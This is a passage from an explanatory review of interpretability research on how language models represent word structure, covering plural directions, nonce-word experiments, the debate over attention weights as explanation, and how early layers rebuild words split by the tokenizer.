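Park and colleagues proved that a suitable way of measuring angles between vectors unifies the three claims. In Llama 2, they found linear representations for plurality and other morphological relations, but not for the relation between a part and a whole.

Lee and colleagues stress that the theory applies only to the last layer, where the model turns its vector into a prediction. A direction there can separate predicting "dogs" from predicting "dog". The model may or may not use the same direction when it reads "dogs", and this may differ between layers and models. Some features aren't directions. For example, transformers arrange the days of the week in a circle.

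### Teaching a model a new plural

Familiar nouns appear many times with "is" or "are" in a model's training data, so testing a model on them can't show whether it has a general representation of number. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra (2026) therefore added two new tokens, [wug] and [wugs], to two models from the Qwen3-VL family, which process both images and text. The names are only for the reader's convenience. Each token is a single unit with its own embedding, so the model can't detect an "-s" in [wugs].

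Studdiford and Misra started the embeddings for the new words [wug] and [wugs] at random values around the average embedding of some singular and plural nouns, then trained only these two embeddings. In one version, other words in the training sentences indicated number, as in "One [wug]" and "Several [wugs]". In the other, the captions were identical apart from the new word ("Look at the [wug]"), and only the pictures showed whether there was one imaginary creature or two.

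The models had to prefer "The tiny [wugs] jump" to "The tiny [wugs] jumps", including in longer sentences with other nouns between the subject and verb. They did better than chance after both versions of the training. After training with pictures, the smaller model preferred the right verb in 74% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. It did better with real nouns.

Studdiford and Misra also measured where the new embeddings had moved. They averaged the embeddings of 500 singular nouns and of their plurals, and used the difference between the averages as a direction:

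position of e = e · (average singular − average plural) ÷ ‖average singular − average plural‖

| Training | Movement of [wug] | Movement of [wugs] |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | +0.088 | −0.051 |
| Pictures | +0.164 | −0.118 |

Positive numbers mean movement towards the singular nouns. All four have the expected sign, and the pictures moved the embeddings further than the sentences did. A likely reason is that these models use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict tokens. Training the model to predict [wugs] after a picture of two creatures pulls its embedding towards a hidden state that already makes plural nouns more likely predictions.

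Before adding the new words, Studdiford and Misra used real nouns to find several interventions that shift the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The most convincing result is that the same interventions generally worked on the new nouns, whether the model had learned them from sentences or from pictures. So the model has a representation of number that new words can share. But it didn't form [wugs] from [wug] and an ending, because it learned the two as separate words.

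### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the sound that follows. The first letter is an unreliable guide to that sound, as in "an hour" and "a university". They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of about 9,000 tokens whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", then tested it on the exceptions. It correctly classified 41 of 41 in a Llama model, 39 of 41 in a Qwen model and 49 of 50 in a Gemma model. After they removed the classifier's direction from the embeddings, a new classifier did no better than chance.

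They then created 500 nonce embeddings for each model. Each began as a random vector z with the same average and spread as real tokens. They replaced its component along the direction d, which has length 1, with a chosen amount α:

z(α) = z − (z·d)d + αd

The model had to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a [nonce]", which gives no hint about the English article. Almost all the nonce tokens led to "a" when α was typical of words that begin with a consonant, and most led to "an" when α was typical of words that begin with a vowel. Only α had changed, and the model couldn't have memorized the articles because the tokens were invented.

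Like an English speaker, the model has to choose the article before producing the noun. Kim and Lee found that they could usually predict the coming noun from the model's hidden state at that point. Changing this state along the corresponding direction reversed the choice of article in up to 84–90% of cases, and in 86% in a model with 70 billion parameters. The nonce test also worked in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French. In Turkish, it involved a true suffix, the "-de" or "-da" that means "at" or "in", whose vowel depends on the vowel before it.

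This is good evidence of a productive pattern, but the pattern doesn't involve composing meaning. "A" and "an" mean the same thing, as do "-de" and "-da". The nonce token has no meaning to combine, and a model could choose every article correctly without representing the meaning of any noun.

The direction might encode "goes with 'an'" more than "begins with a vowel sound", because Kim and Lee labelled the tokens by which article precedes them in Wikipedia. When they asked the models directly whether the nonce noun began with a vowel sound, changing the direction had only weak and inconsistent effects. They also set the feature by hand, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model could work out the sound of a new word from its spelling.

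### Why regular inflection is the easiest case

A shared direction rules out the most extreme kind of storage, in which each word's entry has nothing in common with the others. The model could still store whole words that share features. "Dogs" can be a single token with its own embedding, and training can place that embedding on the plural side because "dogs" occurs with "are" and "these". The model could also rely on analogy. Studdiford and Misra suggest that closeness to known nouns in this space could be the measure of similarity that theories of learning by analogy need.

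The direction may also represent the grammatical feature, plural, rather than the ending. Xia and Kalita's matrix turned "child" into "children" and "woman" into "women", neither of which ends in "-s". The token [wugs] is a single unit with no separate ending.

Directions for regular inflections are easy to find. A plural adds nearly the same information to every noun, and the surrounding words often repeat that information, as in "these dogs are". The inflected form also stays close to its stem in meaning, so even a crude method will often find that form. Past tenses may be harder than plurals in BATS because forms like "followed" are also participles ("followed by"), which occur in different contexts.

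Derivation has few of these advantages. A "provider" provides, but a "cutter" may be a boat, so the step from "provide" to "provider" may not lead from "cut" to "cutter". The surrounding grammar shows that "sameness" is a noun, but not that it means the quality of being the same. A direction for "-ness" might therefore encode only "abstract noun". Affixes with more specific meanings, like those in drug names, allow a clearer test, and researchers have found directions for those too.

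## Do attention weights show which word parts belong together?

A direction for plurals describes the vector at a single position, but a word split by the tokenizer occupies several. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. If the last token of "unhappiness" attends strongly to "un", the model may represent "un" as a prefix.

The phrase "attention weights" can refer to the shares that a head computes for a particular text, such as the invented 0.5 from "appiness" to "un" in the earlier example. These show what the head did in that text. The phrase can also refer to the learned matrices that produce the shares. The matrices stay the same for every text and show how the head tends to treat any pair of tokens. Here, an attention weight is always a share.

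### A large attention weight can have a small effect

A position's contribution to a head's output depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Suppose a head gives one position a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 3. Their contributions then have lengths 0.09 and 0.3, so the second position contributes over three times as much with a ninth of the attention.

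Some positions in real models have very short value vectors. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on a medium-sized version of GPT-2, where the value vector at the start of a text was 19.4 times shorter than average. Because a head's attention weights must add up to 1, a head with nothing to contribute can put most of its attention there, where it has little effect.

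### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a network's predictions. Most of the experiments used LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. These LSTMs read in both directions and produced a hidden state for each word. A single attention step then took a weighted average of these states, which the network used to classify the text.

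Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the input for that word changes slightly. For an LSTM classifying movie reviews, the average rank correlation between this measure and attention was only 0.37. It was about 0.65 for a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention step. Jain and Wallace suspect that the correlation was lower for the LSTM because its hidden state at one word can contain information about any other word in the text.

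The same problem affects words split into tokens. If "unhappiness" is split into "un", "h" and "appiness", the vector at "h" may already contain information from "un" after the first layer of a transformer. A later head that attends from "appiness" to "h" could therefore be retrieving information from the prefix.

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. In one negative review, the network attended strongly to "waste", but very different weights that emphasized "was" gave effectively the same prediction. Even shuffling the weights at random often changed the output very little. Exceptions included medical records of patients with diabetes, where a few words probably determine the diagnosis.

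Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a trained part of the network computes the attention weights, so replacing them by hand breaks the link that made them informative. The search for replacement weights also had too much freedom, because it chose them separately for each review. A typical movie review has 179 tokens, and with that many weights to adjust, it is easy to reproduce a single number.

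Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to make the same predictions as the original while attending as differently as possible. This worked fairly well, so networks can make nearly the same predictions with quite different attention weights. They then gave various sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context, and scored how well it classified the texts on a measure that combines precision and recall. The new weights usually helped this network much less than the original ones did.

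| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped a network that hadn't produced them, so they contain information about which words matter. On a task about types of anemia, however, the alternative weights did just as well. Serrano and Smith (2019) reached a similar middle position in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

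Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which describes how the network reached its answer. An arrow from "ness" to "kind" in a diagram of attention weights is very plausible, but it is weak evidence about whether the model composes meanings, because that is a question of faithfulness.

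In one check, they trained LSTMs with equal attention on every word, and on one news dataset the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention patterns can't explain much about a task that a network does equally well without them. Researchers could easily adapt this check to split words by making a head attend equally to all the available pieces and seeing whether the model still understands the word.

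### Redirecting attention in a transformer

A transformer has many heads in many layers, so information can take many routes. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads in GPT-2 small that tend to attend from a verb to its subject. They used 48 sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", which could continue with "blooming", which fits the flower, or "made", which fits the bed.

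They measured which noun the model treated as the subject by comparing the full sentence with two shorter ones:

subject preference = (P − P_bed) ÷ (P_flower − P_bed)

P is the probability of "blooming" when the only options are "blooming" and "made". P_flower is the same probability after "The flower is", and P_bed is the probability after "The bed is". A score of 1 means the model continues the full sentence as if the flower were the only noun, and 0 means it continues as if the bed were.

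GPT-2 averaged 0.94. When Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun, the average fell to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the flower as the subject. They also compared these heads with random sets of four others, resampling the heads and sentences 100,000 times. The random heads had the larger effect in 12% of the samples, too many to show that the subject heads matter more than others. On a second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, the random heads had the larger effect in only 3.5% of samples, which does support a special role for the subject heads.

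The heads therefore have some influence, but the model seems to have other ways to identify the subject. It may also have other ways to connect "ness" with "kind", even if one head always attends from the suffix to the stem.

### Heads that merge split words

Several studies have found heads that attend within split words. In *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) trained translation models whose attention weights could be exactly zero, which makes patterns easier to see. In an English–German model, one head in the first layer put 99% of its attention inside the current word. It usually attended only to the current token, but when that token belonged to a split or hyphenated word, it often spread its attention over two or three neighbouring pieces.

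That figure is less impressive than it seems, because the current token counts as part of the word. A head that attended only to its own position would score 100%. Correia and colleagues also scored heads by how much attention at least one piece of a word gave to the others. Their two best heads reached 88.5% and 89.8%, while no head in an ordinary transformer exceeded 80%. But this score has a similar flaw, since for unsplit words it measures how much a token attends to itself.

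Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, avoided relying on attention weights by measuring contributions. If several vectors z add up to y, the contribution of each depends on how close it is to the sum:

closeness of z to y = ‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, or zero if this is negative

The double bars here mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's numbers. Suppose "un" supplies (3, 0) and "h" supplies (0, 1), so their sum is (3, 1). The closeness is 4 − 1 = 3 for "un" and 4 − 3 = 1 for "h", so "un" has 75% of the influence and "h" has 25%.

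Ferrando and Voita searched Llama 2 for attention heads that meet two conditions, each in at least 70% of cases. At later pieces of a word, more than half of the head's influence must come from earlier pieces of the same word. At the first piece, the head must have almost no influence (at most 0.005%). They excluded heads that draw on the previous token whether or not it belongs to the same word. Several heads in the lower layers met the conditions and were among the most important in their layers.

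The second condition makes this stronger evidence than the translation study, because these heads are active inside split words and nearly inactive elsewhere. But the vocabulary already separates pieces that start a word from pieces that continue one, so a head can respond to "appiness" as a continuation without any information about prefixes or stems. The method also measures the heads' contributions without intervening on them, so it doesn't show what would happen if they were disabled.

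Kaplan and colleagues compared layers instead of individual heads. They averaged Llama 2's attention from the second token to the first in 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia text. For comparison, they measured attention from single-token words to the token before them, which belongs to another word. In roughly layers 1 and 2, the second token of a split word attended much more to the token before it than a single-token word did. This attention then fell by up to 90%, and in later layers it was lower than for single-token words.

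We would expect this pattern if the model collects the pieces early and then works mainly with the result. Information about the first piece may already be at the last token, so the later fall in attention doesn't mean that the model has lost it. The averages show that pieces of one word interact early, but they don't distinguish a split between morphemes, such as "direct" plus "ing", from a cut through the middle of a stem.

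### What the learned matrices favour

In real text, attention weights depend on several factors at once, including which tokens are present and how far apart they are. Kamoda and colleagues separated these factors in the first layer of GPT-2 small by analyzing its learned matrices, without running the model on any text.

GPT-2 represents word order by adding a position embedding p to each token's embedding e. Before the first attention stage, it also rescales the sum by dividing it by its standard deviation σ. The score that determines how much position i attends to an earlier position j is then:

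score = xᵢWxⱼ + b·xⱼ, where x = (e + p) ÷ σ

W combines a head's query and key matrices, and b comes from a constant that GPT-2 adds to its queries. (Both also absorb some fixed parts of the rescaling.) Substituting the embeddings for x and multiplying out gives six terms:

| Term | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| eᵢWeⱼ ÷ σᵢσⱼ | Both tokens |
| pᵢWpⱼ ÷ σᵢσⱼ | Both positions |
| eᵢWpⱼ ÷ σᵢσⱼ | Current token and earlier position |
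| pᵢWeⱼ ÷ σᵢσⱼ | Current position and earlier token |
| b·eⱼ ÷ σⱼ | Earlier token |
| b·pⱼ ÷ σⱼ | Earlier position |

This works neatly only in the first layer, where the vector at each position doesn't yet contain anything from other positions.

The first term matters most for word parts. It can connect tokens with unrelated embeddings, as this invented example shows, leaving out σ. Let "iens" be (1, 0) and "sap" be (0, 2), so their dot product is zero. Let W have top row (0, 1) and bottom row (1, 0). Multiplying "iens" by W gives (0, 1), whose dot product is 2 with "sap" and 0 with the original "iens" embedding. This head therefore favours attention from "iens" to "sap" over attention to another "iens".

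Kamoda and colleagues calculated this term for real pairs of tokens. With "iens" as the current token, they ranked all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary as possible earlier tokens. In head 7, " sap" came first and "Al" second, which form "sapiens" and "Aliens" when joined to "iens". For "yo", the top token was "Tok".

They then tested whether each head favours tokens that often come just before the current one in a large collection of web text. Their measure, AUROC, is roughly the probability that a token that precedes "iens", for example, scores higher than a token drawn at random. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over current tokens, head 7 scored 0.88, followed by head 11 with 0.81 and head 6 with 0.79. Head 1, which favours attention to copies of the same token, scored only 0.40.

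A head with a low score may still contribute. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the matrices of a small four-layer language model into simpler components, and found that the components in attention layers typically span several heads. Even attention to the previous token, a very simple behaviour, was spread across heads in this model. Testing GPT-2's heads one at a time could therefore miss a pattern that they produce together.

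Together, the position terms concentrate attention on the last few tokens. The last term in the table rises steadily for later positions, and since GPT-2 can attend only backwards, the latest available positions are the nearest. The term for both positions rises and falls in waves but also tends to be high for nearby tokens. Head 7 showed much the same pattern on real text, so it should attend especially strongly to "sap" when it comes just before "iens".

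The term that depends only on the earlier token complicates this. In head 7, it correlates with token frequency at −0.68, so rare tokens get more attention. This would make sense if rare tokens tend to be more informative, but common prefixes like "un" could get less attention as a result.

Kamoda and colleagues point out that merging split words also requires a way to turn this attention off for whole words, and they did not find one. Their method doesn't transfer directly to newer models such as Llama 3, which represent positions differently and have no constant like b. Still, the analysis shows that GPT-2's first layer associates tokens that form words and favors tokens close enough to be in the same word.

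### Co-occurrence or morphology?

The term that links "iens" to "sap" also links separate words, such as "Jackson" to "Peter", "Michael" and "Jesse", and "chloride" to "sodium" and "copper". The pieces it links within words are not always morphemes. "Al" plus "iens" splits the stem "alien", and "Tok" means nothing in "Tokyo". All of these pairs often occur together.

A score for "un" before "kind" would be a single number, like the one for "Peter" before "Jackson". It could show that the head favours the pair, but not that "un" negates "kind". Nor would a score for "er" after "teach" show that "er" refers to the person who does the action. AUROC can't reveal such relations either, because it measures how highly a head ranks frequent neighbours, so a head that perfectly distinguished real prefixes from accidental ones could still get a mediocre score.

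But the matrices are too small to store a separate score for every pair of tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and each query or key in a head has only 64 numbers. To score so many pairs, a head has to use features that embeddings share. For example, if the embeddings of adjectives share a direction, a head could favour "un" before any adjective, including ones that never followed it in training. That head would have learned something more general than which tokens occur together.

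A test for this could compare scores for pairs of tokens with equally frequent combinations:

| Higher score expected for | Lower score expected for | What is equal |
|---|---|---|
| "un" before "kind" | "un" before "cle" | How often the pair occurs |
| "er" after "teach" | "er" after "corn" | How often the pair occurs |
| "un" before an adjective it never precedes | "un" before a noun it never precedes | Neither pair occurs |

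The expectations assume a head that tracks affixes. A head that tracks only co-occurrence should show no consistent difference in any row. Researchers would need many such pairs, matched for the frequency of each token and of the pair, and would have to check that the model's tokenizer can produce them. The last row is the most informative because memory of particular pairs can't help. But even the expected result there might show only that the head distinguishes adjectives from nouns.

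Testing for negation requires an intervention like Timkey and Linzen's. Researchers could block attention from "kind" to "un" in selected heads and see whether the model continues a sentence about an "unkind" person as if the person were kind. They would need to compare this with the effect of blocking it in random heads. "Mankind" is a useful control because it has the same last token but no negation. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) use pairs of split words that share a token in this way and find that the value vectors, not the attention patterns, carry the signal from the first piece. The experiment should therefore also swap the value vectors for "un" and "man".

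With familiar words, blocking attention could also stop the model from retrieving a stored entry for "unkind", which would have the same effect as removing the negation. Invented words are again the decisive test. Researchers could teach a model that "flim" means generous, then ask it about an "unflim" person. If the heads that matter for "unkind" and "unfair" also made the model read "unflim" as "stingy", but had no such effect on "uncle", co-occurrence alone would be a poor explanation.

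## How does a transformer put a split word back together?

Llama 2 receives "northeastern" as four tokens: "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out that none of these tokens means "north" or "east", yet the model uses the word normally. Early attention heads move information between the tokens of a split word, but the model must still combine it into one usable representation of the word. The early layers do this at the word's last token. Researchers call the whole process detokenization.

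### An internal vocabulary

The idea dates from 2022, when researchers noticed neurons in early layers that respond at the last token of a split word or a famous name. A neuron here is one of the numbers an MLP computes between its two matrices. Some neurons near the output seemed to do the reverse. For example, a neuron might respond to "st" and make "rag" more likely as the next token, which helps the model write "straggler".

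Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched the Pythia family of open models for neurons that detect one of 21 two-word terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors". They found many neurons that almost perfectly distinguished a term from either of its words paired with a different word. On a wider sample of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One that responded to "prime factors" also responded to "International Coven".

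Some neurons must respond to more than one word combination, because there are far more common combinations than neurons. A model can still tell the combinations apart by using several neurons together. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each responded to "social security" and to many other phrases. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination in the sample. So if a model has an internal vocabulary, each entry is probably spread over several neurons that also serve many other entries.

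### Token erasure

Feucht and colleagues looked for traces of such a vocabulary in Llama 2 and Llama 3. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at one position to identify the token there and its neighbours. At the last token of a split word or a name, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, both for that token and for the ones before it. They found no such drop at other positions. They call the drop erasure, and suspect that the model overwrites "Star" and "Wars" as it forms a representation of *Star Wars*.

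They then turned the effect into a score for any sequence of n tokens. It measures how far the probability that a probe gives to the correct token falls between layer 1 and layer 9:

erasure score = (fall for the last token itself + falls for earlier tokens inside the sequence − falls for earlier tokens outside it) ÷ (1 + 2n)

The score includes the two tokens before each position. Suppose that at the end of a two-token word, the probability falls by 0.8 for the last token and by 0.7 for the first, and nothing else changes. The score is then (0.8 + 0.7) ÷ 5 = 0.3. A sequence that starts in the middle of a word, such as "g", "ary" from "Calgary", scores lower because the probability also falls for "Cal", which is outside the sequence.

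On 500 Wikipedia articles, this method picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, and 44.9% of them were split words or names. But it missed most of the split words in the articles, and for Llama 3 only 5% of the sequences were words or names. So the score is a poor way to list a model's vocabulary, even if the erasure is real.

Erasure also doesn't mean the model has lost the information, which may only have changed form. A model that represents "northeastern" as a word might well be able to work out the tokens from that representation.

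### Reading the word from one vector

Kaplan and colleagues found evidence of this. They first tested whether Llama 2 distinguishes words from nonwords. They took 10,000 split words from old books and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier that compared each last-token hidden state with its four nearest neighbours was right up to 89% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

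At the second-to-last token, accuracy was only 61%. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes whole words and not just common sequences of tokens. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because the second-to-last position comes before the final token and so has less information about both whether the tokens form a word and how common the sequence is. The classifier also took "Unitarianism" for a nonword and accepted "quadruropic" and "nonwith" as words, which suggests that familiarity matters.

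Kaplan and colleagues next tried to recover the word itself from the hidden state at its last piece. They took words that normally form one token, split them at random ("cats" into "ca" and "ts"), and found the vocabulary entry whose embedding best matched that hidden state. Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding of their own, so for these they inserted the hidden state at the last piece into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word.

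| Words | Test | Success at the best layers | Success in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens, split artificially | Nearest embedding | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Single tokens, split by a typo | Nearest embedding | about 40% | 66% |
| Always split | Model repeats the word | 64% | 77.4% |

The last row is the most surprising, because the model had never received such a vector as input during training. From that one vector it wrote out all the tokens of the original word, so the vector still encoded which tokens they were, despite the erasure. Repeating a word doesn't require understanding it, though. The other 22.6% of these words never came out correctly from any layer, and Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model's internal vocabulary may not include them.

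When the researchers added these hidden states to the vocabulary as new tokens, Llama 2 correctly predicted them in Wikipedia text 17.1% of the time. When they used the average of the pieces' embeddings instead, accuracy was 7.1%. In Arabic the difference was larger, 40.2% against 11.7%. The early layers therefore produce a considerably more useful representation of the word than an average of its pieces.

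Kaplan and colleagues think the MLPs supply the word. In the typo experiment, MLP outputs started to match the original word a few layers before the hidden states did. They also split words like "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then cancelled the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, in about 5% of layers. The share of words recovered fell from 85% to 18%, while cancelling random MLP outputs had little effect. This result is partly circular, because removing vectors that point towards "eating" leaves a hidden state that points less towards it. A test of the model's behaviour is more convincing. When they split the names of countries and asked for the capitals, the model answered 88% correctly. Random cancellations reduced this to 74%, and targeted ones to 41%.

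### "Po" plus "or"

Busigin and Pinter split words that Llama 2 normally reads as a single token, and used activation patching to find out what each component contributes. They measured how well the model rebuilt a word by its canonicity, which is the cosine similarity between two hidden states near the end of the network, one at the last piece of the split word and one for the same word as a single token. If the model rebuilds the word well, the two should be nearly the same. Canonicity also predicts the model's behaviour. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's most likely next token matched the one for the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

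Some splits work much better than others. "Po" plus "or" has a canonicity of 0.91, while "err" plus "or" has only 0.48. The two words share their last token, so any difference between them at that position must come from the first token, by way of attention. The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on "po", "or" and save the attention output at "or" in Layer 1. (Busigin and Pinter count from zero, so this is the second layer.)
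2. Run the model on "err", "or", but insert the saved vector at the same place.
3. Let the rest of this second run continue normally.
4. Compare the late hidden state at "or" with the one for the single token "poor".

Over 6,409 such pairs, the late hidden state in the second run had a cosine of about 0.43 with the other word (the equivalent of "poor" here) before the patch, compared with about 0.95 in the first run. The patch closed 53% of this gap, raising the cosine to roughly 0.71 (0.43 + 0.53 × 0.52). No other single component, in any layer, had as large an effect. The patch also raised the model's agreement with the most likely next token after the other word from 3.5% to 27.6%. Inserting a vector from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9%.

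Attention also moves information between separate words, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiment with pairs like "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that works for both kinds of pair, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for separate words and 50.8% for split words.

A second set of pairs shares the first token instead. The tokens "fo" and "lder" rebuild "folder" well (0.94), but "fo" and "od" rebuild "food" badly (0.51).

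| Pair | Piece that differs | Gap closed by Layer 1 attention | Largest gap closed by one MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| po + or, err + or | First | 53% | 28% (Layer 2) |
| fo + lder, fo + od | Last | 1% | 53% (Layer 1) |

The 1% makes sense because both attention outputs draw on the same "fo". They are nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, so swapping them changes very little. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention delivers a signal about the first piece and the MLP combines it with the last.

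The evidence is stronger for attention than for the MLP. Patching the MLP's output from the "folder" run into the "food" run may transfer only information about "lder", which later layers could then combine with "fo". Patching from a run on "ho" plus "lder" would be a useful control. If that also pushed the result towards "folder", the Layer 1 MLP might not be combining the parts.

Busigin and Pinter traced most of the attention effect to three heads, which together closed 39% of the gap, almost entirely through the value vectors at the first piece. The output of these heads has an average cosine of only 0.053 with the whole word's embedding, so it is far from a complete representation of the word. The researchers describe it as a nudge in the right direction, which the MLP then uses.

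### Longer words and other models

Words split into more tokens take more layers to put back together, but not many more. Patching the hidden state at the last token closes 80% of the gap by Layer 2 for a two-token word and by Layer 6 for a six-token word. The middle tokens help by passing information along. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the hidden states at all the middle positions with those from a failed run, canonicity at the last token fell by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. The drops from replacing each position separately added up to less than the drop from replacing them all at once, so when one position is corrupted, the others can partly compensate.

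They found the same division of labour in twelve models from eight families, though the number of layers varied. These are the layers at which 80% of the gap had closed in five of the models:

| Model | How it represents word order | Two tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Rotation | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 2 | Rotation | 2 | 5 |
| BLOOM | Penalty for distance | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo | Learned position vectors | 5 | 11 |
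| GPT-2 XL | Learned position vectors | 7 | 17 |

Models of the first kind rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the attention weight depends directly on how far apart two tokens are. This should make it easy for a head to attend to the previous token. A model with learned position vectors first has to compute the distance from two absolute positions, which may take several layers. Busigin and Pinter haven't tested this explanation, but GPT-J and GPT-Neo are a useful comparison because they share a tokenizer and training data, though they differ in size.

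Early hidden states can also be used to predict whether a model will put a split word back together successfully. In Llama 2, a single direction in the hidden states after Layer 2 separated successful from failed splits with an AUROC of 0.94. That figure somewhat overstates the accuracy of the prediction, because Busigin and Pinter compared only the best and worst fifths.

### Retrieval or transformation?

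Kaplan and colleagues describe the last stage as retrieval, in which the combined pieces are used to retrieve the word's entry from a lexicon held in the MLPs. Busigin and Pinter describe a continuous transformation, in which the MLP computes the word's representation from its two inputs. The difference matters for composition because a transformation might generalize to new words, whereas retrieval needs an existing entry.

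Busigin and Pinter's main argument against retrieval rests on an experiment in which they multiplied the Layer 1 MLP's output by a factor α. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1, then declined. They argue that the lack of a threshold or step rules out a discrete lookup.

This doesn't follow, because scaling a retrieved vector would also have a smooth effect. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0), the MLP retrieves a stored vector (0, 1) and adds it, and the whole word's vector is (1, 1).

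| α | Hidden state after the MLP | Cosine with the whole word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | 0.95 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1.00 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 0.95 |
| 4 | (1, 4) | 0.86 |

The curve has the same shape as the one Busigin and Pinter found, although here the MLP only retrieves. A fairer test would be to change the MLP's input gradually and see whether its output jumps from one word to another.

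Kaplan and colleagues' evidence is no more decisive, because an MLP output that matches "eating" could be a stored vector or a newly computed one, and cancelling it would do the same damage in both cases. They also call their lexicon "soft", meaning that a word's representation combines several vectors and may come from more than one layer, which is close to a continuous transformation.

Research on names shows how blurred the distinction can be. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied how five MLP layers of a language model identify an athlete's sport from a two-token name. This has to involve stored facts, because nothing about "Michael" or "Jordan" separately implies basketball. If the layers simply added up a contribution from each name, this equation would hold:

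f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

The team found that most of the MLP layers respond to a large extent to the particular combination of names. But they found no single step in which the model looks up the athlete. The layers built on one another's results, information about the sport accumulated fairly gradually, and different neurons mattered for different facts about Michael Jordan. A model can therefore store knowledge about a person and still retrieve it gradually.

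Models' success with unusual splits rules out the simplest form of retrieval, a table with one entry per token sequence. A tokenizer normally cuts the same string the same way, so Llama 2 would have had almost no chance to learn that "po" and "or" together spell "poor". Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025) found in *Broken Tokens?* that models handle splits that never occurred in training fairly well, but do worse the further a split is from the normal one.

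Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, went to the extreme and gave models single letters without word boundaries. They then checked how many of the text's normal tokens were among the five best matches for the hidden state at any position. These are the results for a set of school science questions:

| Model | Correct answers, normal tokens | Correct answers, single letters | Normal tokens recovered |
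|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

Removing the correct token's direction from the hidden states at its letters made the answers much worse if the removal began in an early layer. So did blocking attention between letters of the same token. The rebuilt tokens therefore seem to matter, but they may not fully explain performance, because Qwen did very well even though Yang and colleagues could recover only about half of its normal tokens.

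A model must use what it has learned about spelling to rebuild a word from a combination of pieces it has never received. It can therefore recognize the same word from different splits, even if it then retrieves a stored entry for that word.

Some designers now add a lookup table to the transformer. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary transformers "simulate retrieval through computation" when their early layers rebuild common names and fixed phrases. Its module uses the last few tokens to look up stored vectors and adds them to the hidden state, with less weight if they don't fit the context. For a fixed total size, models predicted text best when about a fifth to a quarter of their inactive parameters (those not in use for a given token) went into the table. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a study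 of similar tables for another model family. The success of these tables suggests that lookup could do much of what early layers do, but not that ordinary transformers do it that way.

### Recognizing a word is not composing its meaning

Whichever account is right, rebuilding "poor" from "po" and "or" is not semantic composition. "Poor" and "error" share no meaning that comes from "or", and "po" contributes nothing about poverty. The pieces identify the word as letters do, so its meaning has to come from what the model has learned about "poor" as a whole. A function maps the two tokens to the word's meaning, but only in the weak sense in which Zadrozny's tables are functions.

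Feucht and colleagues describe split words as non-compositional because nobody could predict the meaning of "patrolling" from its tokens, "pat" and "rolling". But the word's meaning follows regularly from its morphemes, "patrol" and "-ing". So a model might have to recognize "patrolling" as a stored word only because the tokenizer didn't split it between its morphemes.

Nor does detokenization seem to favour real morphemes. Busigin and Pinter list words for which one split works well and another fails:

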